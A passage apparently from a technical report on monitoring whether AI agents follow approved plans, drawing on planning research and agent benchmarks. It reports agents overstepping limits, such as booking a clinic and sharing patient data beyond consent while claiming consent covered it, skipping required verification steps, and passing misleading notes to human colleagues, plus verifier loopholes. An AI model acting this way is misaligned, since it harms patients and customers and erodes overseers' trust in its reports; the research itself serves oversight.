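Sometimes the plan hindered the model. After Liu and colleagues excluded bugs with inconsistent results, each model had between four and 16 bugs that it fixed only without a plan. In the runs they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, which it then kept trying to satisfy. The researchers warn that the models may have seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also ran the project's existing tests, which is good practice but lowers phase fidelity because the plan didn't include it.

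The reordered plan put patching before reproduction. Devstral-small still usually reproduced the bug first, and its order compliance fell to about 0.75. A strict definition would count each of those runs as a deviation, even though the agent was overriding a poor instruction. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order and performed about as well as before. Liu and colleagues conclude that compliance should be treated as a signal rather than maximised, and suggest using it to trigger reminders. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models, so a monitor could try a reminder before halting the agent.

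These models are well behind today's best, which may follow plans more reliably. They may also have better reasons when they don't.

### How often agents keep their own plans

Oota and colleagues report in their summary that 22–45% of runs kept the declared plan on three sets of tasks. Their detailed results give the following percentages.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
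| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The summary's range covers the first three rows, but Gemma-4's 12.1% on bug fixing is well below it. The paper is also inconsistent about WebArena. Its text gives 66–69% and plans averaging under four steps, while the detailed results give 42–68% and averages of five to seven steps.

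Plan length mattered on the household tasks too, where Gemma-4 kept 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because a plan counts as kept only if the agent keeps every step. If an agent had a 90% chance of keeping each step, it would keep 59% of five-step plans and 31% of eleven-step plans. The observed drops are often much steeper. One reason may be that each run had a limit of 24 actions, so some agents probably ran out before they finished a long plan.

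Even people found it hard to decide whether an agent had followed its plan. Two annotators judged the same 100 household runs and agreed on 71% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35. The automatic checker agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. In one household task, the plan was to put a pillow on the sofa, then look for a second pillow and fetch it. The agent had already seen both pillows on the same armchair, so it didn't look again. Whether it skipped a step is debatable, and because the results depend on judgments like this, the percentages in the table are rough.

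Oota and colleagues also built an executor that follows a plan step by step and can't replan. They compared it with agents that had a plan but could ignore it. Gemma-4's success on bug fixing rose from 13% to 25% with the executor, while DeepSeek-V4's success on WebArena fell from 47% to 37%. The comparison is loose because the agents that could ignore their plans also chose what kind of plan to write, but the results fit Liu and colleagues' finding that strict compliance helps some agents on some tasks and hurts others.

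### Language models as judges

A language model can read the plan and the log and judge whether the log follows the plan. This avoids writing a mapping in advance and should allow valid alternative routes. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, built a set of such judges, including one that checks only adherence to the plan. On 59 test runs, it found 89% of the adherence errors that human experts had marked, but only 52% of its flags matched a marked error. The true share is probably higher, because Jia and colleagues noticed that the experts had missed some errors. Even so, a monitor that halted at every flag would have made many unnecessary stops.

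The judge's scores agreed with a human's in 86% of runs on a three-grade scale. *MANTRA* (2026) objects that language models' verdicts vary, and when Jia and colleagues ran the judge five times on the same logs, its consistency was 0.83 out of 1. That is decent for research, but it means the same log can sometimes lead to a halt the first time it is judged but not the second.

How well a judge detects deviations depends heavily on what it sees. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) took correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Two-thirds of the faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged these runs exactly as often as the correct originals. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200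 of these runs and none of the 100 correct ones. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged all the correct runs too.

The perfect score comes from an easy test, because every correct run followed the same six-step script and the judge never had to accept a harmless variation. Mohammadi also tried a rule that required the tools to be used in a set order. It raised no false alarms on the scripted runs, but it flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that had passed the other checks.

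## Checking whether the plan can still reach its goal

In run 5, the executor performs all eight steps in the listed order, so any comparison of the log with the plan gives it a perfect score. But another team has added a table to the old database since the approval, and the executor's log doesn't record this. To find out whether the new table matters, the monitor has to look at the databases and work out whether the remaining steps would still produce what the approver wanted.

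Researchers in automated planning call this execution monitoring. A planner predicts what the world will be like after each step, and a monitor compares the predictions with what it observes. Mismatches are common, so the monitor has to separate those that endanger the goal from those it can ignore.

### Shakey's triangle tables

Shakey was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS wrote its plans, and another called PLANEX supervised their execution. STRIPS described each action by its preconditions and its effects. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action. The effects are the facts the action makes true (the add list) and those it may make false (the delete list).

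*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) lists three questions that PLANEX had to answer at every step. Has the plan produced the expected results so far? Which part of it should come next? Can the robot carry out that part in the current state?

PLANEX used a triangle table for each plan, with one column per action. Each column lists the facts its action added, row by row, until a later action deletes them. An extra column on the left holds facts that were true at the start. The table also marks every fact that a later action or the goal needs. To find what must hold before the third action, PLANEX took the third row and all the rows below it, but only the columns to the left of the third action. This rectangle is called a kernel. If all its marked facts hold, the third action and everything after it can go ahead, provided the actions work as described.

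PLANEX checked the kernels from last to first and resumed the plan at the first one it found to hold. This let it skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. If no kernel held, it called STRIPS to produce a new plan.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a robot that has to push three boxes together. The robot finds the first two boxes already side by side, so PLANEX skips that push. The robot then finds that a door it believed was open is closed, and STRIPS plans a route through two other doors. An approver would probably welcome the skipped push, but the detour is a new plan that nobody has approved.

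### Regressing the migration's goal

A monitor can work out what must hold before each step by starting from the goal and moving backwards. The regression of a condition through an action is the weakest condition that must hold before the action for the original condition to hold after it. If ψ is a set of facts and *a* is an action that deletes none of them:

R(ψ, a) = (ψ without the facts that *a* adds) plus the preconditions of *a*

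If the action deletes a fact in ψ, no earlier state will do.

Here are the migration's last three steps. "Copied" means the new database holds the records, and "frozen" means nobody can write to the old one. "Matched" means the checksums agree, "tested" means the backup has passed its test, and "live" means the application uses the new database.

| Step | Preconditions | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Compare checksums | copied, frozen | matched |
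| Switch the application | matched, tested, frozen | live |
| Clean up, except the backup | live | clean |

Suppose the goal is {live, matched, backup, clean}, where "backup" means that a backup exists and "clean" that the leftover files are gone.

1. The clean-up supplies "clean" and needs "live", so {live, matched, backup} must hold before it.
2. The switch supplies "live" and needs "matched", "tested" and "frozen", so {matched, backup, tested, frozen} must hold before it.
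3. The comparison supplies "matched" and needs "copied" and "frozen", so {copied, backup, tested, frozen} must hold before it.

None of these steps uses the backup, but all three conditions include it because the goal requires it. If someone deletes the backup during the comparison, the monitor can therefore raise the alarm immediately.

The original plan described the step only as "clean up leftover files". If the author had written "backup" on that step's delete list, regression would have failed at the first attempt, because no state before the clean-up could lead to the goal. That failure would have revealed the problem in run 3 before anyone approved the plan.

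"Tested" is a different kind of precondition. The switch would work without a tested backup, so the precondition is there only because the author chose to require it. Without that requirement, run 2 would pass every check.

### Validity and optimality

Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, call a plan valid in a given state if the preconditions of every remaining action will hold when its turn comes and the goal will hold at the end. They describe monitoring as a loop:

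1. Observe the current state, and stop if the goal holds.
2. Check the regressed condition for the last step, then for the one before it, and so on back to the first.
3. Execute the first step found whose condition holds, then return to the beginning of the loop.
4. If no condition holds, replan.

This generalizes what PLANEX did. Fritz and McIlraith prove that the loop executes a step only if the plan is valid from that step onwards, and that it always picks the latest such step. A change in the world invalidates the plan if the remaining steps no longer reach the goal.

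A plan can also remain valid but stop being the best one available. To check for this, the planner saves the alternatives it considered, with a formula for the cost of each. When something unexpected happens, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that depend on a changed fact. In one example, an agent is about to buy goods at a nearby market. A price change at a market it never considered makes no difference, but a larger order might make a cheaper market worth the longer drive.

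Fritz and McIlraith tried this on 2,574 variations of such shopping problems, each with one fact changed. Their test was on average 209 times faster than replanning from scratch, and about 140 times faster on a second kind of problem. The shopping plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases and had become invalid in 105. In the other 684, the monitor called for replanning, which confirmed the existing plan in 340 of them. A monitor that halted at every mismatch would have stopped 2,469 valid plans to catch 105 invalid ones. The changes were artificial, so this ratio won't carry over to real databases, but it suggests that a mismatch alone is a poor reason to halt.

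There is also little reason to halt an approved plan just because it is no longer optimal. The approver accepted this plan, so an executor that finds a better one should propose it and wait for an answer.

### Viability of partial-order plans

For a partial-order plan, which permits its actions in several orders, Muise and colleagues replace validity with viability. Such a plan is viable in a state if at least one of those orders ends with a sequence of actions that the agent can execute from that state to reach the goal.

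For example, just before the switch in run 2, only the backup test, the switch and the clean-up are left. In the strict list, the test comes before table creation, and creating the tables again would fail because they already exist. A monitor for the strict list would therefore find no remaining part of the list that works and would signal that a new plan is needed. But some of the 16 permitted orders put the test right before the switch, so the plan can still reach its goal.

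Muise and colleagues' "2 to 17 times faster" figure (6 on average) refers to the time needed to look up the next action in 500 random states. They measured it on plans with a single order, so the speedup came from compiling the conditions into a decision diagram in advance, not from loose ordering. "Up to 2.5 times more robust" means that the monitor could find a next action in up to 2.5 times as many states, some of which could never occur in practice.

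The advantage was larger on problems designed so that loose ordering would help. In one set, random events kept making facts false. The sequential monitor's chance of reaching the goal fell towards zero as the plans got longer, while the viability monitor always succeeded. However, *k* steps with no orderings between them produce 2^*k* − 1 conditions, which became unwieldy above about 15 steps. The migration's orderings keep the total down to 15 conditions, compared with eight for the strict list.

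### Observing the state

These tests assume that the monitor knows which facts hold, but some facts are hard to observe directly. A monitor might instead infer that the application can reach the new database from a firewall rule, a valid password and a running server. Planners call the rules for such inferences axioms. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) regresses conditions through actions that depend on axioms to find a set of underlying facts that is sufficient for the plan to work. If the model is right, a monitor that checks for these facts will never continue an invalid plan, but it may halt a valid one because other sets of facts might also be sufficient.

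The method cut the number of facts to check by up to about 70%. Little and Muise then changed one fact at a random point in each simulated run. They conclude that their monitor avoided replanning roughly half the time, but the recovery rates they list are lower, averaging about 37% on the smallest instances and 19% on the largest across eight kinds of problem.

A monitor can also mistake an attempted action for a completed one. Suppose the executor sends the command to switch the application and the connection times out. The switch may or may not have happened. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, keep separate records of what an agent attempted, what evidence there is of an effect, and what progress the system accepts. Their example is a robot that has to put an object in a cabinet:

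- If the robot tried to open the cabinet and reliable evidence shows that it stayed shut, the robot may try again where the rules allow a retry.
- If the cabinet was open and something has since closed it, the robot should reopen it. The first opening still counts as a success.
- If the robot has placed the object but can't confirm it, it should look for evidence or stop, and shouldn't place the object again.

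Li and colleagues also prove that in some cases no controller can guarantee, all at once, that it will finish the job, never duplicate an action and never falsely report success. This happens when a second attempt at the action would do harm if the first had worked, and nothing the system can observe shows whether it did. For an approved plan, the plan's author should normally give up the guarantee of finishing and have the monitor halt and ask.

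Checking whether a request took effect before retrying it does not always prevent duplicates, because the first request may still be on its way when the check finds no effect (*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, 2026). *RetryBench* (2026) therefore counts an unjustified retry as an error even if it causes no duplicate.

In simulation, Li and colleagues' system completed all 14 tasks it was allowed to complete, with proper evidence and no forbidden commands. An agent that called the devices directly completed 11 with proper evidence and sent 14 forbidden commands across the 17 test conditions. The researchers wrote the device descriptions by hand, and mistakes in the system's model can make it halt needlessly. In one of six further tests, the system failed to start because it required a step to make a fact true when it already was.

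### Run 5 and the causes of a mismatch

Whether run 5 is still on track depends on how the author wrote the goal. If the goal is to have the 40,000 customer records in the new database, the added table doesn't affect any fact in the regressed conditions, so the plan is valid and the monitor should let it continue. If the goal is for the application to have everything it had before, the plan is invalid because no remaining step copies the new table.

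In the second case the monitor should halt the run, but the instruction to "halt on deviation" doesn't cover this because the executor hasn't deviated. The definition therefore needs a separate rule for plan invalidation, and the record of the halt should state that the executor was not at fault.

Fritz and McIlraith trace mismatches to noisy sensors, outside events and faulty models. After ruling out a bad observation, the monitor needs to distinguish three findings.

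| Finding | How the monitor can tell | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The executor departed | The trace doesn't conform to the plan | Apply the plan's rules on deviation |
| The world departed | The plan was valid at approval and isn't now, and the trace doesn't explain why | Halt at a safe point and ask the approver about a revised plan |
| The plan was wrong from the start | The plan was already invalid at approval, or an action didn't work as described | Return the plan to its author |

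To tell the last two apart, the monitor needs a record of the relevant facts at the time of approval. If the extra table had existed then and nobody had noticed it, the application would break in the same way, but the author would need to correct the plan rather than ask the other team what it had changed.

More than one finding can apply to the same run. The main finding for Run 3 is a faulty plan, although an approver might reasonably expect a capable executor to ask before deleting the only backup. *EMPIRIC* (2026), which covers robots that learn how objects behave, describes a purer case of a faulty model. A robot lifts two blocks that it believes are glued together, and they come apart. Since repeating the lift would achieve nothing, the robot may then revise its plan, gather more information or correct its model of the glue.

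### Why validity is not authorisation

A plan can be valid, meaning that it will work, even if the executor lacks permission for some of what it is doing. Fritz and McIlraith's test checks only the current state, regardless of how it came about, and they explicitly allow for an agent that has varied its actions along the way. Their test would therefore not detect that an agent had emailed the customer list to a stranger, and neither would the causal-link test for extra actions.

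*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples involving an invoice. In the first, the application approves changing the invoice's status from "pending" to "paid". The update succeeds but also triggers an automatic notification that nobody approved. In the second, the company puts the vendor on a blocklist after the approval. The payment would still go through, so the plan to pay the invoice is still valid, but the approval no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues have the approving party state the permitted changes in advance, because an agent that stated them itself would be checking its own work. The definition should separately include limits on side effects like the notification.

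The planner in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) separately checks an action's preconditions and the application's authorisation rules before each call. It can add supporting calls to a plan as long as the result is valid, but validation can't establish whether an added call is necessary, so redundant lookups pass too.

During recovery, it is easiest to confuse reaching the goal with following the approved plan, because a replanner searches for any valid route to the goal. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a controller that tests a recovery plan before the agent may use it. The controller rejects the plan as stale if the resources or the agent's permissions have changed since the test.

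### Turning the approver's assumptions into conditions

An approver accepts a plan partly because of what they believe about the world, and the monitor can check those beliefs only if somebody writes them down. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, by Veloso, Pollack and Cox, proposes monitoring only the features of the world that were reasons for planning decisions. The same idea works for approval. Whoever writes the checks asks the approver what would have made them refuse the plan, then turns each answer into a condition to check at a set time.

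| Assumption | Condition | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| The approver has seen every table in the old database | The list of tables matches the list saved at approval | Before the freeze and before the switch |
| No other service needs to write to the old database overnight | No other service has an open write connection | Before the freeze |
| There is room for the backup | Free space exceeds the size of the old database | Before the backup |
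| The approval still stands | The approver hasn't withdrawn it, and the plan's text hasn't changed | Before every step that changes data |

In run 5, the first condition fails before the executor has changed anything, which is the least disruptive time to halt. The approver can then decide whether the new table matters.

A stricter method is to reject the plan after any change. Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, does this with saved plans. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that each saved plan includes the serial number of the infrastructure record it was based on, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if that number has since changed. This method needs no model of the goal, but it also rejects plans that the change doesn't affect. Exact matching is reasonable for a list of tables, which seldom changes, but it would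 be impractical for the customer records before the freeze, because customers keep updating them.

Some failed conditions shouldn't stop the work. HashiCorp's *Custom Conditions* describes Terraform "check" blocks, which test the infrastructure as a whole without blocking execution. A failure may also be temporary. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that the driver won't reach for several hours. If the backup server is unreachable at nine o'clock and the plan doesn't need it until eleven, the monitor should check again later.

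Approvals can also go out of date quickly. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running, such as a sensor network. Of the approvals that were correct when given, 3.4–24.7% had become wrong eight simulation steps later, with no attacker involved. The researchers then gave each approval an expiry time, roughly the distance from the limit divided by the recent rate of change. If the backup disk has 200 gigabytes more than it needs and is losing 20 an hour, the approval lasts about ten hours. This reduced the share of approvals that had become wrong to 0–1.8%, although a sudden change can still make an approval wrong before it expires.

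Even a check made just before an action leaves a short gap in which conditions can change. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a purchase that waits for human review while another purchase uses up the same budget. The system can check the budget again after the reviewer approves or reserve the money beforehand. The migration's author could similarly have the freeze block new tables as well as new records. A check of the table list just after the freeze would then stay accurate until the switch.

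## Judging the result or judging the procedure

By the morning after run 2, the company has a working application, a backup, and all 40,000 records in the new database. The only thing missing is the backup test, which the executor skipped.

Whether run 2 deviated depends on the definition. A trace definition requires the executor to keep to the approved actions, while a state definition requires only that it reach the approved end state. Run 2 fails the trace definition and passes the state definition. If deleting the backup counts as clean-up, run 3 can pass the trace definition and fail the state definition.

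Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly separates the result from the procedure. An agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

### Why the route often doesn't matter

Many tasks, like the migration, can be done well in more than one way. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on tests for customer-service agents, therefore accepts any sequence of actions that leads to the target state.

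An executor may also find a better route than the plan's author did. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a task from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems, in which a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The airline doesn't allow changes to those tickets, but it does let basic economy passengers change cabin. The model upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed for other tickets. The benchmark scored this as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal.

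Anthropic considers the solution legitimate, but concedes that in other contexts, cleverly getting around an intended constraint could count as gaming the rules. The airline might see this case that way, since it presumably charges less for basic economy because passengers can't change their bookings. The example also doesn't clearly favour state definitions. τ²-bench grades mainly on the final state of the database, and the task's author had approved only one final state, in which the booking was unchanged. A state definition doesn't restrict how the AI reaches a result, but somebody still has to list the acceptable results.

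### Steps that are owed to someone

A patient's consent matters even if the appointment would look the same without it. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by ordering a walker. A program checked every action as the agent took it, and no language model contributed to the grade. Agents needed permission for protected actions and a confirmed source for each fact they used, and some actions were prohibited outright.

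Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one of these rules. In 164 of them the agent lacked a necessary permission, and most permission failures in the study concerned the patient's consent. In one run, Claude Opus 5 got a patient's consent to contact his primary care office. It then booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and member number, and claimed that his consent covered this.

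The agents don't seem to have broken rules to save effort. Among runs that reached every outcome, those that broke a rule took 80 steps on average and the others took 56. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route that the researchers had verified as safe, the share of runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. This is encouraging for approved plans, provided they include the consent.

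### What a check of the final state can miss

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, compares the database at the end of a conversation with a goal state annotated in advance. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much two options would save. The agent passes if that return is the only change to the database and its replies contain both amounts, regardless of what it looks up along the way.

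Judging an agent by the final database works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they were confident that no ambiguity remained. Few people who write approved plans will do this. Yao and colleagues also concede that a full score may not be sufficient. An agent could break the shop's policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

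AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps, also tests for collateral changes. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, distinguishes the postcondition, which requires that the requested change happened, from the frame condition, which requires that nothing else changed. In one AppWorld task, the agent sends payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which tables changed, that older requests are intact and that each new request matches what its receiver owes. But they don't count the new requests, so an agent that sends the same request twice passes.

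Abrich took correct runs of 48 tasks and repeated the last change in each run. In six runs, which came from two types of task, the repeat added an unwanted record and the tests still passed. The tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out or altered the requested work, so they checked the postcondition much more reliably than they detected extra changes. One extra assertion for each type of task, on the number of new records, caught all six duplicates.

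WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, had a different gap. A script on the page sets a flag if the agent fills in a field that the task didn't mention, but submitting the form loads a new page, which can clear the flag. All 36 runs with an unrequested field passed when the check ran only after submission. Abrich designed the errors after reading the tests' code, so these counts don't indicate how common such gaps are.

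Checking more of the state would close both gaps, but some harms leave nothing in the final state to check. Suppose the migration's executor hits a permissions error, makes the backup file public for ten minutes to get around it, and then makes it private again. The final state is what the approver wanted, but anyone could have downloaded the customers' records during those ten minutes.

### Successful runs that broke the rules

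Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, estimated how many of τ-bench's recorded successes hide a violation. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task, then counted a success only if it also passed six tests:

- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- Its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls.
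- It reported data as the tools had returned them.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's direct questions, or explained why not.

Cao and colleagues score each test 1 or 0 and multiply the scores, so failing any one test cancels the success. The last column below shows the share of recorded successes that this removes.

| Tasks | Model | Recorded success | Success with all six tests | Successes removed |
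|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Several of the tests concern what the agent told the customer, so the range of 27% to 78% is not a rate of skipped steps. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues examined by hand, policy breaches in the agent's actions or decisions made up 24% to 35% of the errors, depending on the model.

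False statements can still do damage that the database doesn't show. In one GPT-5 run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed a regular membership, but transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The run got full marks because the database hadn't changed, but the colleague might have paid her compensation because of the note.

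GPT-5 was also the judge, so it graded its own runs along with the others. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed about 95% of the flags. They also confirmed 89% of a separate sample of 150 judgments. Most flags were right, but the checks provide little evidence about how many violations the judge missed. The six tests also count a slightly wrong statement as heavily as a forbidden refund, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

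Some of the successes were accidents caused by the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy didn't allow. The agent refused and offered her a new booking. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. The database stayed the same and the run counted as a success. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the run would have failed, because the task's author hadn't anticipated any change to the database.

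### Releasing one step at a time

If the procedure matters, the plan's author can try to make the executor follow it. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran 15,475 trials in which four models worked through standard operating procedures from 13 business domains. In one setting, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server released the steps one at a time, waiting for the model to report that it had finished each step before releasing the next.

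In the "know your business" domain, which involves verifying business customers, 31–49% of each model's correct answers bypassed the prescribed verification tools when the whole procedure was in the prompt. The share fell to 0–8% when the procedure was delivered one step at a time. Schabert and Peters say in their introduction that these answers used none of the prescribed tools, but their measure counts any trial in which the model called fewer than half of them.

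Much of that fall came from losing correct answers. Across the four models, correct answers dropped from 259 to 178 out of 360, while correct answers reached by following the procedure rose only from 147 to about 175. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the company runs the checks. If it has to show a regulator that it verified each customer, a correct guess is of little use.

The next table covers 12 domains. "Followed" means the model called at least half of the expected tools. Changes are in percentage points.

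| Model | Trials that followed the procedure | Change in correct answers | Change in correct answers that followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | +2.3 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | −2.5 | +0.4 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | −3.8 | −1.7 |

Giving the models one step at a time helped the smallest model follow the procedure but reduced accuracy somewhat in the other three. The changes of +2.3, +0.4 and −1.7 could be due to chance. The losses were largest in procedures with many branches, where the models couldn't look ahead. On video classification, the rate of correct answers that had followed the procedure fell by 21.6 points on average.

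The measure of adherence is loose, because it ignores the order of the calls, their arguments and what the model did with the results. When Schabert and Peters required the model to call every expected tool instead of half of them, adherence under stepwise delivery fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They warn that their list of expected tools isn't reliable enough for the stricter test.

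An executor that follows a procedure faithfully also repeats the procedure's mistakes. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse domain because its barcode tool contradicted the correct answers in 41% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 got 45% of those tasks right when it received one step at a time, and 57% when it had the whole procedure and could ignore the tool.

### Which steps to bind

Treating every written rule as binding would produce a very large number of flags. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a language model to extract rules from agents' instructions and check runs against them. In 48 (83%) of 58 τ²-bench runs with a perfect score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule. But 449 of the 723 violations they counted for that model were for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Sharma and colleagues ask how designers should separate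 instructions that an agent must obey from those that are advisory.

One way to draw the line is to ask when checking the result would be enough. It is enough if the result shows whether the step did its job, if it would show this on an ordinary run, if there is still time to fix a failure, and if nobody but the approver has a claim to the step. The author should therefore bind a step in any of these cases:

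- **It produces evidence.** A verified answer and a lucky guess can look identical afterwards.
- **It protects against a rare harm.** Most runs would end well without it, so a good ending proves little.
- **It is irreversible.** By the time anyone sees the result, it is too late to object.
- **It is owed to a third party.** The approver can't give consent on a patient's behalf just because the appointment went ahead.

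Otherwise the author should bind the step's result and leave the method to the executor. For the migration, this gives:

| Step | Bind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze writes | The step, until the switch | A customer's edit at the wrong moment could be lost, though on most nights none would be |
| Back up the records | The result | Any method that gives a complete backup will do |
| Test the backup | The step, before the switch | Evidence, and protection against a rare harm |
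| Create the target tables | The result | Anyone can inspect the tables |
| Copy the records | The result | The comparison shows whether the copy is faithful |
| Compare checksums | The step, after the last copy | The switch relies on this evidence |
| Switch the application | The step | Hard to reverse once customers change records in the new database |
| Clean up | The step, with a list of files | Nobody can undo a deletion |

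An anxious approver could imagine a rare harm for almost any step, so the author should have to name the harm, or the person the executor owes the step to. Most of the violations Sharma and colleagues counted would fail this test. It is hard to name anyone harmed when an agent sends a message and a tool call together. Their agents also sometimes added up prices without the mandatory calculator, but anyone can check a sum, so the author can require a correct total instead. Checking that a cancellation went through is different because tool calls can fail silently, and the check provides the evidence that this one didn't.

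Anthropic's example of a refund grader similarly mixes the two kinds of requirement. The ticket must end up resolved and the refund processed, and the agent must have verified the customer's identity.

The author shouldn't average the requirements, though, because an average can hide a missing test just as a fitness score can. The training method in *EnvFactory* (2026) uses a weighted sum:

reward = α × trajectory score + (1 − α) × state score − γ × length penalty

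Suppose the trajectory score is the share of planned steps that appear in the log, the weights are equal and there is no length penalty. Run 2 then scores 0.5 × 7/8 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.94. A sum like this may be useful in training, but a monitor needs something closer to the product Cao and colleagues use.

Run 2 is a hard case for the rule because nothing went wrong. Suppose one backup in 200 is unusable and one migration in 50 needs its backup. If the two are independent, skipping the test leads to disaster about once in 10,000 migrations. A company that ran one migration every night would wait 27 years, on average, for the first disaster, so it could not learn from a record of good results whether the test was worth doing. The rule still requires the test, so run 2 deviates, and making the executor run the test before the switch adds only a short delay.

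A state definition that requires a backup test must also require that the test happen before the switch. If the approved end state included only "a passing test report exists", the executor could satisfy it by testing the backup after the switch, when the test could no longer protect the night's work.

It doesn't have to include the command. If the executor restores the whole backup to a spare server and the application runs on it, that is better evidence than most tests the author might have had in mind, and the monitor should accept it. The wording "Before the switch, show that the backup can be restored" would allow this, but run 2 would still deviate.

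## Setting limits on conditions, effects and resources

It is still unclear whether Run 4's time and cost count as deviations. After the copy tool failed, the job took nine hours and cost $520, although the plan gives "about six hours and $200". Those figures might be limits, or a guess that the plan's author included so that the bill wouldn't surprise anyone.

An envelope defines deviation by setting limits in advance on conditions, effects and resources. The executor may act freely within those limits, and crossing any of them counts as a deviation. This approach suits work where people can't predict the steps but can list the dangers.

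### Operational design domains

Rules for self-driving vehicles rely heavily on envelopes. Nobody could write down every turn of the wheel for a taxi journey, so the manufacturer declares the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself, called its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles, defines the ODD to include restrictions on weather, place, time of day and type of road.

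The definition closely follows SAE J3016, the engineering standard that grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At levels 3 to 5, the driver may stop paying attention because, according to a vehicle regulation on EUR-Lex, only these systems can handle every situation reasonably expected within their ODD without the driver's help. This assurance does not apply outside the ODD. ISO 34503 gives manufacturers a shared vocabulary for describing ODD conditions.

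Under the EU rules, the conditions that a vehicle must recognise include:

- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- the category of road
- the geographical area, if the ODD restricts it.

The vehicle checks that the conditions hold before it starts driving itself, and it has to respond if one of them stops holding, so it must be able to detect whether each one holds. The conditions in an AI plan must be detectable too. "Only while the backup server answers within two seconds" is easy to monitor, unlike "only while the network is healthy."

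The European Commission leaves the boundaries to the manufacturer, but UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets some of them itself. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, covered highways at up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*). An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). Starting with narrow limits and widening them later seems sensible for AI executors too.

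The rules are still changing. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h, as part of lifting a cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June. That regulation can't take effect before late January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the agreement six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect in about a month.

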